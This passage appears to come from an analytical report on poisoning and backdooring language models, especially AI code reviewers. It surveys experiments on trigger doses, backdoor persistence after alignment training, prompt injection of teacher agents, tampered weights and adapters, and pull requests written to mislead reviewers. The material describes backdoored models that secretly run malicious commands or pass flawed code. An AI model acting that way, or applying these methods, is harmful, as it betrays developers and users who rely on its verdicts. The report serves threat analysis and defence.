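A more complicated behaviour took far more poisoned examples to implant. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to act as a programming agent that secretly ran an extra, malicious command when the trigger was present. They made 161 training runs, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, which they defined as one that succeeded at least 90% of the time. A training set with 750 poisoned examples,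 49% of the total, also failed to produce one. Backdoors became common only from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

Near that boundary, the results depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in the random numbers used in training had success rates between 23% and 99.7%. The usual measure of training progress was almost the same in all four. An attacker who can only plant data can't rerun the training until the attack works, so they would need to plant comfortably more than the minimum number of poisoned examples.

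When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models began running the malicious command without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice. An attacker who contributes a small part of a large dataset is unlikely to reach that proportion.

Adding clean data can even strengthen the attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits that carried a white patch and a false label, along with some correctly labelled digits of other kinds. When the team later put the patch on those other digits, the classifier gave the attacker's label 9.8% of the time. After the team added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled examples of the same digits they had poisoned, the rate rose to 60.5%.

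Clarke and colleagues attribute this to contrast. If every example of a certain kind is poisoned, the model could associate the false label with either the patch or that kind of example. When there are also clean examples of the same kind, only the patch predicts the false label. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, where it depended on clean data that closely resembled the poison. Unrelated data weakened the effect, and a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary.

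Past code reviews are the similar kind of data, since nearly all of them cover ordinary changes and have honest verdicts and no trigger. Adding more of them can't be relied on to stop the poison from working. The finding also means that someone who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone may see no effect and wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

### Clean training after the poison

Clean examples have a different effect when they come after the poison than when they are mixed in with it. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining models that reliably switched to German, this time on clean text, and the backdoor gradually faded. Three ways of distributing the poison had all produced success rates close to 100%, but the backdoors faded at different speeds, and the team found no rule to explain why.

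When Llama was fine-tuned on all the poisoned examples first and then on ordinary instruction data, the backdoor had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

The team also simulated alignment training, the stage in which developers teach a model to behave acceptably. Because speaking German stood in for bad behaviour, they trained the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the success rate of the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor to below 30%. The simulated alignment brought the rate close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter open model. However, this training directly opposed the behaviour the attacker wanted. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor would train against that behaviour only if normal training happened to include it.

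### Backdoors that survived alignment training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training. It tested two backdoors in Anthropic models, one of which made the model write vulnerable code when the trigger was present. Standard safety training mostly failed to remove them. They were most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. However, the backdoors were added by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, so the work didn't establish that someone who can only add text to the web could achieve the same.

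In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots in two stages of training on clean data: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

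Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after both stages. One used a trigger that made the model output gibberish. It worked on up to 100% of prompts, and the effect survived even when the team reduced the poison to 0.001% of the tokens. Another used a trigger that made the model repeat its private instructions. The third used no trigger and biased the model toward one of two products or toward a false answer to a factual comparison. Its effect was weaker than that of the gibberish attack.

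The fourth attack tried to make the models comply with harmful requests. It failed because the models never learned the behaviour, not because alignment training removed it. They had seen too little text to answer such requests coherently, and often produced nonsense when the trigger was present.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues ran the published test that comes closest to a modern programming agent. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poisoned, and then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor made the agent run one particular malicious command. The clean training consisted of SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, in which the model tried tasks and received rewards from automatic checks.

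The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary-looking text that would appear naturally in a user's request. The other was a rare string in material that the agent read while doing something else. The table shows the success rates after all three clean stages, for the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents.

| Model size | Ordinary text in the request | Rare string in other material |
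|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The clean training stages barely weakened the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rates had been low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Supervised fine-tuning taught it that format, which revealed the backdoor. A developer who tested only the pretrained model might have missed it.

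Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once, so these percentages are higher than the success rate on a single attempt. If the chance were the same on every attempt, a score of 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt. The measure makes sense for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, but it overstates how well the attack would work on a reviewer that examines a pull request once. An attacker could submit the change again, but each rejection would give people another reason to look at it.

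The 0.1% dose was also large. It was about half a million documents, since 0.0005% of the training data was 2,500 documents by the paper's figures. When the team reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with a tenth as many documents. The low-dose figures are imprecise, because each came from a single training run and a dose 20 times larger did slightly worse, at 0.8%. The way the poisoned documents were written also mattered. With the less effective way, the ordinary trigger's success rate in the largest model was 3.2%.

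### Poison at more than one stage

These experiments all used clean data in the later training stages. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines an attacker who poisons two stages. The models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, first learned during SFT to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Poisoning about 90 of the examples that taught refusal, or 2% of them, made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time.

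Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO then reduced that rate to nearly zero. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), a separate reward model scores the answers, and the main model is trained to produce higher-scoring ones. A developer who saw only these results would conclude that ordinary alignment training had solved the problem.

The conclusion did not hold when the preference data was also poisoned. In the PPO experiments, poisoning the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself, but it produced a strong backdoor when the earlier stage was poisoned too. PPO with clean data had apparently left part of the first backdoor in place, and the later poison reactivated it.

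Clean DPO seems to have removed more of the effect. When Sanderson and colleagues put a clean DPO stage between SFT and a poisoned PPO stage, the original backdoor did not return. The danger also depends on whether attackers coordinate. Sanderson and colleagues present their results as a warning about several attackers poisoning one model, but the strong combined effects came from runs in which both stages used the same trigger. When the triggers differed, the later one dominated, and after PPO the earlier one had no measurable effect. Attackers who poisoned the same model independently would therefore gain little from each other. A single attacker would need access to two datasets, which developers may well get from different suppliers.

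### From gibberish to excusing a flaw

The figure of 250 documents may not hold for more complex backdoors, because it comes from making a model produce gibberish, which is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviour such as backdooring code, which earlier work had found harder to achieve. Later results support that caution. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 examples in fine-tuning, and 2,500 documents in pretraining barely worked for Hu and colleagues, even though both backdoors only had to produce a fixed command. Hu and colleagues say they did not test subtle flaws adapted to each codebase.

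Teaching a model to overlook a flaw may be easier than teaching it to write one, since the defect detectors learned to do so from a few hundred mislabelled functions, sometimes as few as 21. The number of examples needed also depends heavily on what the model can already do. The weakly pretrained models of Zhang and colleagues did not learn to comply with harmful requests after seeing about 100 million poisoned tokens, while Llama, which could already hold a conversation, learned to comply from 100 fine-tuning examples. A competent code reviewer likewise knows how to write an approving review, so the poison would only have to teach it when to write one. A company that fine-tunes its own reviewer on labelled examples can reasonably assume that tens to hundreds of bad labels would be enough to poison it. There is no comparable estimate for poison that enters through pretraining, because nobody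 has published an experiment that traces a false verdict on code from the pretraining data to a finished reviewer.

Model size is the other large gap. The largest model these teams pretrained had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models. The trends don't suggest that size protects a model. Souly and colleagues found almost no effect of size, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern for most of their attacks. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better, but that finding rests on three models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Commercial developers also train their models far more after pretraining than any of these experiments did, including extra stages on selected high-quality data that Hu and colleagues did not reproduce.

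How much persistence matters depends on where the poison enters. If it is in the reviewer's own fine-tuning data, there may be no later stage to remove it. Retraining won't help if the company keeps the old examples and adds new ones, because the model will learn the backdoor again each time. A company that downloads a poisoned model and then fine-tunes it on honest reviews is better off, because its data will contain many flawed changes with the correct verdict. This routine training works against the attacker's goal, much as the English answers worked against the switch to German. No one has tested whether it would erase the backdoor in a reviewer or leave traces that later poison could revive.

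## How poisoned data or altered weights could reach a reviewer

In the experiments so far, the researchers controlled the training data or the whole training run. A real attacker has to get poisoned data into someone else's training set or get someone else to run altered weights, and premise 3 depends on whether that is feasible. Some routes are open to anyone while others require inside access, and they give the attacker different amounts of control. The experiments on judge models showed that an attacker who can set the verdict on a piece of code is in a much stronger position than one who can only supply the code.

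### Public code and web pages

Pretraining data is the easiest kind to reach because anyone can publish a web page or a code repository. Developers gather both automatically, in quantities too large for anyone to read. But a developer may not collect a particular file, or may discard it when removing duplicates and low-quality text.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues first showed in practice that an outsider could influence the data developers collect, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after someone compiles the list but before a developer downloads the images. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. They also found that datasets built from periodic copies of Wikipedia were vulnerable to malicious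 edits, even if the edits stayed up only briefly.

How much data an attacker needs to poison depends on the behaviour they want. Teaching a model to produce gibberish took only 250 documents, a far smaller share of the data than Carlini's 0.01%. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the text to plant their most effective backdoor in a small programming agent.

An attacker who targets a reviewer faces another difficulty, because publishing flawed code doesn't label it as sound. Public pull requests include reviewers' comments, so some verdicts enter the pretraining data along with the code. But a developer who later trains the model to review code will choose other examples, which the attacker doesn't control.

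One safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file. If the people who compile a dataset publish a hash for each item, later users can discard anything that no longer matches. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, recommends hashes, digital signatures and a record of where the data came from and who has handled it. A hash doesn't help if an item was already malicious when the compilers first saw it.

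### Shared fine-tuning datasets

An attacker can also contribute examples to a shared fine-tuning dataset, or publish a new one and hope developers adopt it. This is harder than putting up a web page, but it gives the attacker control over the labels. The experiments on defect detectors suggest that this control is valuable, since 21 mislabelled functions were enough to plant a backdoor with the most effective trigger.

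*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this route on agents that use software tools or browse the web. The attacker poses as a data provider and has to know what the agent sees and which actions it can take, but needs no access to its weights or training run. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* (Boisvert, Puri and Drouin) reports that poisoning as few as 2% of the training records made an agent leak confidential information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. In the smaller of the two training sets, 2% is about 80 records.

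An established dataset is hard to tamper with after its release because many people hold copies and can compare them. An attacker has a better chance before the release or with a new dataset. Labels can also go wrong without anyone tampering with the dataset. If the people assembling it treat code as sound until a project reports a flaw, the project's contributors influence the labels.

### Annotators, users and past reviews

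Developers hire people to write and grade training examples. A dishonest annotator has roughly the "partial access" that produced mixed results with the judge models. A developer can give the same example to several annotators and look for anyone who keeps disagreeing with the rest. This check works less well for subtle flaws, because honest annotators miss them too.

Far more people can influence a model through user feedback. *AI Integrity* (2026), an analysis of how to defend models against backdoors, points out that attackers could gradually shift a model's behaviour by manipulating the feedback a laboratory learns from, without breaking into any internal system. The paper reports no experiment. For a code reviewer, the feedback might be developers' ratings of its comments. Everyone else's ratings would dilute the attacker's, and the attacker could probably make the reviewer lenient about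 a whole class of flaw more easily than tie its verdict to a secret cue.

When a company fine-tunes an AI reviewer on its own past code reviews, everyone whose approvals it recorded is in effect an annotator. An employee or contractor could supply tens of bad labels over time by approving flawed changes. But each approval would be under that person's own name, and someone who can already get that many flaws merged has little need of a poisoned reviewer. Labels based on events, such as whether a change later caused an outage, are harder to fake.

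### Records collected from other agents

Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly let a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks and then train a cheaper "student" on the records. Boisvert and colleagues found that this practice opens a route for attackers who can't directly alter the training data.

The attacker only has to control a web page or tool output that the teacher model reads. Instructions hidden there lead the teacher to take a harmful action, and the developer's system saves a record of it. A student model trained on that record learns to take the same action when it reads similar text. The effect persists in the student's weights instead of ending with one task, as it would in an ordinary prompt injection.

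Developers often keep only the records in which the teacher completed its task. That filter doesn't remove the poisoned records, because the teacher completes the task and also takes the harmful action. Boisvert and colleagues chose how much of each environment to poison, and their experiments produced 200 poisoned records out of about 4,000 in a retail customer-service setting and 1,242 out of about 54,000 for web browsing. A real attacker would have to guess which pages a teacher will visit, and the teacher would have to follow the hidden instructions on them.

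The nearest equivalent in code review would be a small reviewer trained on a larger model's reviews. The filter could be more useful there, because a reviewer that passes a flawed change has failed at its task, whereas an agent can leak data and still complete a customer's order. A developer who already knows which changes are flawed would discard that review, but one who accepts the larger model's verdicts without checking them would keep it.

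### Downloaded models and adapters

An attacker who publishes a model has full control over its training and can rerun it until the backdoor works, but can't control who downloads the model or what they use it for. Several demonstrations from 2026 show that altering a model takes few resources. None of them included a test of whether a victim would install the altered model.

The broadest of these is *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by Mada, from the security company AISLE. Mada altered five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with between 8 billion and about 120 billion parameters. Each alteration used a single adapter and one graphics processor for between 14 minutes and a few hours, at a computing cost of about $30. The altered models still repaired security bugs correctly, but each added an extra line of code in all 613 tests on Linux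 kernel code and in none of the 328 other tests.

The extra line was harmless, and Mada calls the experiment a toy example. Most of the kernel tests used code that was absent from training, but that code came from only four files. The models also wrote patches rather than reviewing them. AISLE sells a competing security platform that customers can run on their own machines, and the post ends with a sales pitch for it. The company therefore has an interest in making other people's downloaded models look dangerous, though the results agree with the academic work.

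Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at the code-security company Semgrep, carried out another demonstration (TechNews, 2026, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*). Ten training examples were enough to make an open-weight model regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely, according to Antipov (2026) in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones. The demonstration took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Priyadarshini (2026) in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

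Antipov gives no success rate and mentions no trigger, so the result is hard to compare with the published experiments. The figure of ten examples is also a poor guide to the other routes, because someone who slips ten examples into another company's dataset can't make them most of what the model sees, as a person who runs the training can.

The most detailed of the 2026 studies is *Kerkoporta*, by Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft and Northeastern University. They altered two open-weight models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to run a malicious command when they came across a trigger while working on code. The best version succeeded in 96.2% of trials on projects it had not seen in training. The first stage needed one high-end graphics processor and the second needed four, so a small team could do this work.

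The attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects depended heavily on the amount of poison. It averaged between 33% and 63% at the lower of two doses, depending on the model and the command, and 84% to 95% at the higher dose. The models also acknowledged the trigger in their written reasoning, so someone who read it might have noticed the attack. When the team trained versions without that acknowledgement, the success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less.

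The closest parallel to a poisoned reviewer is an example in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post about a model altered with fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. According to the post, if such a model were used to screen email for fraud, it would confidently classify anything from the attacker's domain as safe.

### Getting somebody to install the altered model

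A stranger's upload has to compete with the original model, which is free and comes from a well-known developer. One way to attract users is to perform better. After the second stage of training, Syros and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.6% on a test of terminal tasks, compared with 31.0% for the original. On a test of software repairs, it scored slightly lower than the original, at 40.9% compared with 42.9%. The larger model scored lower than the original on both tests, unless runs that hit the time limit are excluded. A poisoned model can therefore look like an improvement, but the evidence is mixed. Boisvert and colleagues also report that their backdoored agents got better at normal tasks.

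The attacker can't choose the software around the model either. Syros and colleagues trained their backdoor on records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where it succeeded 97% of the time in the smaller model and 91% in the larger. In OpenAI's Codex, which issues commands in a different format, the rates were 37% and 63%. A verdict is a simpler output than a command, so a backdoored reviewer might transfer to other software more easily, but nobody in this group of studies tested one.

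Many companies will fine-tune a downloaded model before they use it. In *Malice in Agentland*, a backdoor in the starting model survived fine-tuning on clean data, so fine-tuning on a company's own honest reviews may not remove one either. The result might not apply to that case, though, because the starting models were heavily poisoned and the clean data taught ordinary tasks, whereas honest reviews would train the model directly against the backdoor.

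### Insiders and stolen access

An insider who can write to a model's stored weights can install a poisoned model without persuading anyone to download it. *AI Integrity* describes a "model swap", in which an adversary trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate weights with the poisoned ones. The attacker has the same freedom in training the model as someone who publishes one, and the victim is certain to use it.

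The change can also be very small. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a second Microsoft study from November, which involved no retraining. The researchers edited fewer than ten rarely active neurons, the small computing units that make up a model, and the model then issued an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The main obstacle is getting access to the weights. An employee might have it, but an outsider could also get it through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so even a company that built its model entirely in-house is exposed.

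The standard defense against tampering is to sign the weights. The developer publishes a digital signature that matches only those exact weights, and the user checks it before running the model. *AI Integrity* recommends signing checkpoints, the saved copies of a model, and verifying them at each stage of development. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends signing and verifying training data too, so that a platform can confirm exactly which checkpoint it runs. Keeping the original weights also helps with detecting tampering. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify suspicious edits, and Pogorelec adds that reliable detection requires comparing the model with the unmodified version.

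A signature shows who approved a file, so it is only as trustworthy as that approval. In June 2026 the Miasma worm, a self-spreading program that attacked software packages, got around signature checks. Attackers hijacked a publisher's credentials and released 32 malicious packages with supply-chain integrity signatures, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. Signing also can't reveal poison already in a model when its developer signs it, whether the poison came from the training data or the developer.

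Sources disagree about how much provenance can achieve. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that weights are worse than ordinary programs because an expert can take a program apart to find out what it does, but nobody can yet do this for a model. It calls for independent auditors with access to the data and training stages. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* agrees about provenance but argues that documented lineage, training that others can reproduce, and evidence of tampering are what matter, not whether anyone can read the weights. Reproducible training would solve the problem of poison introduced before signing, but it is a lot to ask of a developer whose training run costs millions of dollars and who treats the data as a trade secret.

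### Real incidents

None of these sources contains a confirmed case of a poisoned code model in production. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft had not seen attackers use its neuron-editing technique. This lack of known cases is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary malware, because a good backdoor leaves few signs and most users have no way to look for one.

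PoisonGPT, a model altered to give false information and uploaded to a public hub, showed that an altered model could sit there looking just like the real one. Mada cites it as evidence that the threat "has already happened in the wild", but also calls it a demonstration, and it was not an attack on a company's code.

Attackers have used AI products to spread ordinary malware. On October 29, 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses what appears to be the same extension, which gave attackers lasting remote access. "Backdoor" here has its older meaning, a hidden way into a computer. The malicious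 code was in the extension, and Claude itself was unchanged.

Model files can also carry ordinary malware. Some older formats let a model file run code as soon as someone opens it, and researchers have found malicious examples on public hubs. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) explains that safer formats and file scanners address this problem but don't examine how the model behaves once it is running. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction between a file that executes malicious code and a model that has learned a conditional instruction. A company that scans its downloads and finds nothing has ruled out only the malicious code.

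These incidents bear on premise 3 because they involve the step that the demonstrations left out, which is getting developers to install a tampered product. Attackers can do this through channels that developers trust, at least for a few hours. An altered model would be no harder to distribute through the same channels. So far, though, the attackers who managed it chose malware that gave them immediate control of the machine, which is worth more to most of them than a reviewer that might one day approve flawed code.

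### Closed reviewers and reviewers built in-house

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that most AI-assisted coding relies on closed models, which run on the provider's computers. Customers of these providers never handle the weights, so the easiest attacks can't be used against them. A company that fine-tunes its own reviewer from a downloaded model is exposed to nearly every route of attack.

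| Route | Closed reviewer from a large laboratory | Reviewer fine-tuned from a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Public code and web pages | Open to anyone, with little control over the result | The same, through the base model |
| Shared datasets | Depends on what the laboratory uses, which it seldom discloses | Likely, if the company has few labelled reviews of its own |
| Annotators and feedback | Hired annotators and large numbers of users | Mostly the company's own staff |
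| Records from other agents | Possible at the laboratory | Possible, if a larger model writes the training reviews |
| Published models and adapters | Does not apply | The cheapest route, with the most control |
| Stored weights | Requires access to the laboratory's systems | Requires access to the company's systems |

The closed model's advantage comes with two drawbacks. An attacker who did succeed would reach every customer at once, and those customers would have to rely on the laboratory to compare the weights with an earlier copy and inspect the training data. The company with its own reviewer can make both checks itself if it kept the original weights and has people who know what to look for.

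The company can also remove much of the risk with a few simple precautions. Taking the base model directly from its developer and checking the signature avoids models uploaded by strangers, the route that the 2026 demonstrations made look so cheap. Refusing adapters from unknown publishers avoids the same risk in add-ons. The remaining risk is mainly in the labelled examples, where the company has to trust whoever judged each piece of code to be sound.

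Premise 3 is therefore easy to accept for a company that installs models, adapters or labelled data from sources it hasn't checked. For a closed reviewer from a large laboratory, the premise is still mostly conjecture. An outsider can probably get text into the pretraining data, but there is no evidence that this would produce a false verdict on code. The routes that offer real control require access to the laboratory or its suppliers.

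## What poisoning adds to a reviewer's ordinary errors

Poisoning a reviewer helps an attacker only with flaws that the reviewer would otherwise catch. AI reviewers already approve many flawed changes, and an attacker can try to mislead an unpoisoned reviewer with the pull request itself. Premise 4 depends on how much a backdoor would add to these easier methods.

### How many flaws a sound reviewer misses

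The most realistic test uses code changes that introduced real vulnerabilities. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues collected 265 such changes from nine critical systems, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. Eight frontier models, working as agents, reported between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. Among tools built specifically for security review, OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer, mostly because it abstained, while Anthropic's Defending Code found 7.7 points more at a higher cost.

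For most other benchmarks, researchers take the change that fixed a known vulnerability, undo it and submit the result as a new pull request. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) also builds its cases from fixes, which avoids the need to identify which earlier change introduced the vulnerability.

Reviewers do much better on these reversed fixes. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 of them with neutral descriptions. Claude Code rejected 16 of 17, and CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, rejected 13 of 16. CodeRabbit's three misses came from a bug in the product, and it rejected all three once the researchers emulated a fix. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 159 reversed fixes, each with a working exploit to confirm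 the flaw. A reviewer running on Claude Sonnet 5 approved 6.3% of them at the first review, when the descriptions were still neutral.

Chen and colleagues tested their own reviewer, PRGuard, on a mixture of reversed and incomplete fixes. PRGuard proposes a specific vulnerability and then checks each step of the explanation against the repository's code. Running on GPT-5.5, it blocked 43 of 63 flawed changes and five of 50 sound ones. On DeepSeek v4-pro, it blocked 49 of the flawed changes and four of the sound ones.

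| Study | Test cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 265 changes that first introduced a flaw | 22% to 68%, across eight models |
| Chen and colleagues | 63 reversed or incomplete fixes | 22% and 32%, with two models |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 33 reversed fixes | 6% for Claude Code, 19% for CodeRabbit |
| Gong and colleagues | 159 reversed fixes | 6% at the first review |

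A "miss" in the first row means that the reviewer did not report the flaw, and in the other rows that it did not block or reject the change. The kind of test case probably matters more than this difference. A reversed fix usually deletes a security check visibly, whereas many real flaws are missing checks that nobody wrote. PRGuard identified all 37 flaws that came from visibly removing a protection, with either model, but only three of seven in fixes that left one protection out. When Chen and colleagues showed the models only the changed lines of 12 changes with a missing check, GPT-5.5 blocked one and DeepSeek blocked none. The models may also have seen some of these published vulnerabilities during training.

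The largest of these benchmarks is less useful for measuring ordinary errors, because every pull request in it has a deceptive description. For *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026), Melo, Fogliato and colleagues reversed the fixes for 150 vulnerabilities and wrote 15 descriptions for each, making 2,250 pull requests. They showed these to two small models and kept the 1,062 that at least one of them approved. Eight reviewers, including those two models, then judged the remaining pull requests under instructions that did not mention security. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected about 70% or more whatever the description, while weaker models rejected fewer than 40% with some descriptions. Removing the easy cases lowered every reviewer's score, especially those of the two small models, because at least one of them had already approved each remaining pull request.

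### The right verdict for the wrong reason

These rates also depend on whether blocking a change for an unrelated reason counts as catching its flaw. In one production case from Chen and colleagues, a pull request let users supply the identifier of a saved run, and existing code elsewhere loaded that run without checking which project it belonged to. Users of one project could then reach another project's data. CodeRabbit blocked the change, but because of an unrelated problem with how the browser displayed secrets. A programmer who fixed only the reported problem would have left the access flaw in place.

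The team measured this gap by deciding in advance which vulnerability a review of each case had to identify. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of 31 flawed changes but identified the real flaw in only 16. PRGuard, running on DeepSeek, blocked 22 and identified the flaw in 22. Both tools blocked 9 of the 14 changes whose flaw was a missing check, but CodeRabbit identified the flaw in 3 and PRGuard in 9.

PRGuard's lead over CodeRabbit comes entirely from 12 production vulnerabilities that the team had discovered using PRGuard running on GPT-5.5. CodeRabbit identified four of those, and PRGuard running on DeepSeek identified ten. Each tool identified 12 of the other 19. The study is therefore better evidence that reviewers often block code for the wrong reason than that PRGuard solves the problem.

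A high catch rate can be misleading. In an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues on whole files, five of six models flagged more than 95% of vulnerable files, but they also flagged at least 88% of the files in which programmers had fixed the vulnerability. Some of the alarms on fixed files pointed to other real bugs, but three quarters of those the team checked by hand were false. When a model correctly flagged a vulnerable file, it cited the wrong flaw in 46% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

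If a reviewer blocks an attacker's change for an unrelated reason, the attacker may be able to get it approved by fixing that problem, without poisoning the training data. Verdicts also vary by chance. When Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard twice on the same 44 changes, up to a quarter of the verdicts differed.

On the code changes that Yang and colleagues collected, a backdoor that always worked would let through an extra 78% of flaws with the best model but only 33% with the worst. An attacker therefore gains the most by poisoning the strongest reviewers. An attacker who doesn't mind which flaw gets in has less reason to poison a reviewer, since reviewers already miss some kinds of flaw far more often than average.

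### Misleading a reviewer that nobody has poisoned

Attackers can also mislead an unpoisoned reviewer during review, through prompt injection or subtler means. Melo and colleagues found that some reviewers rejected a flawed change under one description and approved the same code under another, and they recommend checking every claim an author makes against the code. Alexopoulos and colleagues eventually got misleading pull requests approved in 32 of 33 cases, and removing the description, commit message and code comments before review restored detection to its baseline. Gong and colleagues found that the changed code itself misled Sonnet 5 in 20.8% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 15.7%.

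Cleaning the surrounding text can't fix that last problem, so Gong and colleagues tried other defences on the 33 cases in which Sonnet 5 had approved flawed code. Telling the reviewer to check whether a revision removed the root cause caught 23 of them. Re-examining the whole change each time caught 22, static analysis 20 and a stronger model 18. None of these defences made the reviewer reject the genuine fix for any of the 33 vulnerabilities.

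Misleading text seems to work less well on newer reviewers. When Gong and colleagues retested the approaches from the two earlier studies, the attacks succeeded in only 1.3% to 8.2% of cases, although the test cases and the number of attempts also differed from those in the earlier studies. If this trend continues, attackers will have more reason to try other methods.

### Cues that nobody planted

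A natural backdoor is a feature of the input that flips the answer of a model trained on unpoisoned data, much as a planted trigger would. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), a separate team from PRGuard's, trained three small models on clean functions from Devign, the dataset behind the poisoned defect detectors. They then searched the models for natural backdoors, looking only for cues in the names of variables and functions. The cues they found made CodeBERT pass 57% of the functions it had judged defective, UniXcoder 74% and CodeT5 only 10%. Planted triggers worked on nearly 100% of such functions in all three models.

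The likely cause is bias in the training data. If a name happens to appear mostly in functions with one label, the model can learn to rely on the name, the same shortcut a planted trigger exploits. In tests on code search and summarisation, removing the biased part of a cue weakened the cue much more than removing any other part. Changing the training settings for CodeBERT's defect detector made little difference.

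Using natural cues is easier than poisoning because the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the training data. The cues sometimes carried over to other models trained on the same data, so the attacker may not need access to the target model either. But the detectors in this study were right only 60% to 66% of the time, and the evidence from larger models is weak. Of three cues that worked on a small model trained to imitate GPT-3.5's summaries, only one worked on GPT-3.5 itself, and it worked 12% of the time.

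Some of these cues also barely qualify as "natural." One was a long compound name, part of which never appeared in the dataset. Searching for such a name is close to constructing an adversarial input. Chen, Sun and colleagues distinguish natural backdoors from adversarial inputs by origin, since a natural backdoor comes from a correlation the model learned from honest data.

### Telling a natural cue from a planted one

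The most direct test is again to compare the model with a copy trained on clean data, since a natural cue should work on both. Most users of a downloaded model couldn't run this test, because they have neither the data nor the budget.

A cue's success rate is a rougher guide to its origin. A rate near 100% suggests a planted trigger, but a low rate could come from either a planted trigger or a natural cue, since some planted triggers barely work when little of the training data is poisoned. The model's internal activity may help tell them apart. In CodeBERT's deeper layers, functions with a planted trigger formed a separate cluster, while functions with a natural cue stayed mixed in with ordinary ones.

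Older research on image classifiers suggests two further tests. *K-Arm*, from *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021), relies on an asymmetry that natural features are supposed to lack. A planted trigger easily changes one label to another, but a cue for the reverse change is hard to find. The results on code cast doubt on that rule, because CodeBERT's natural cues flipped 57% of verdicts from defective to sound but only 18% from sound to defective.

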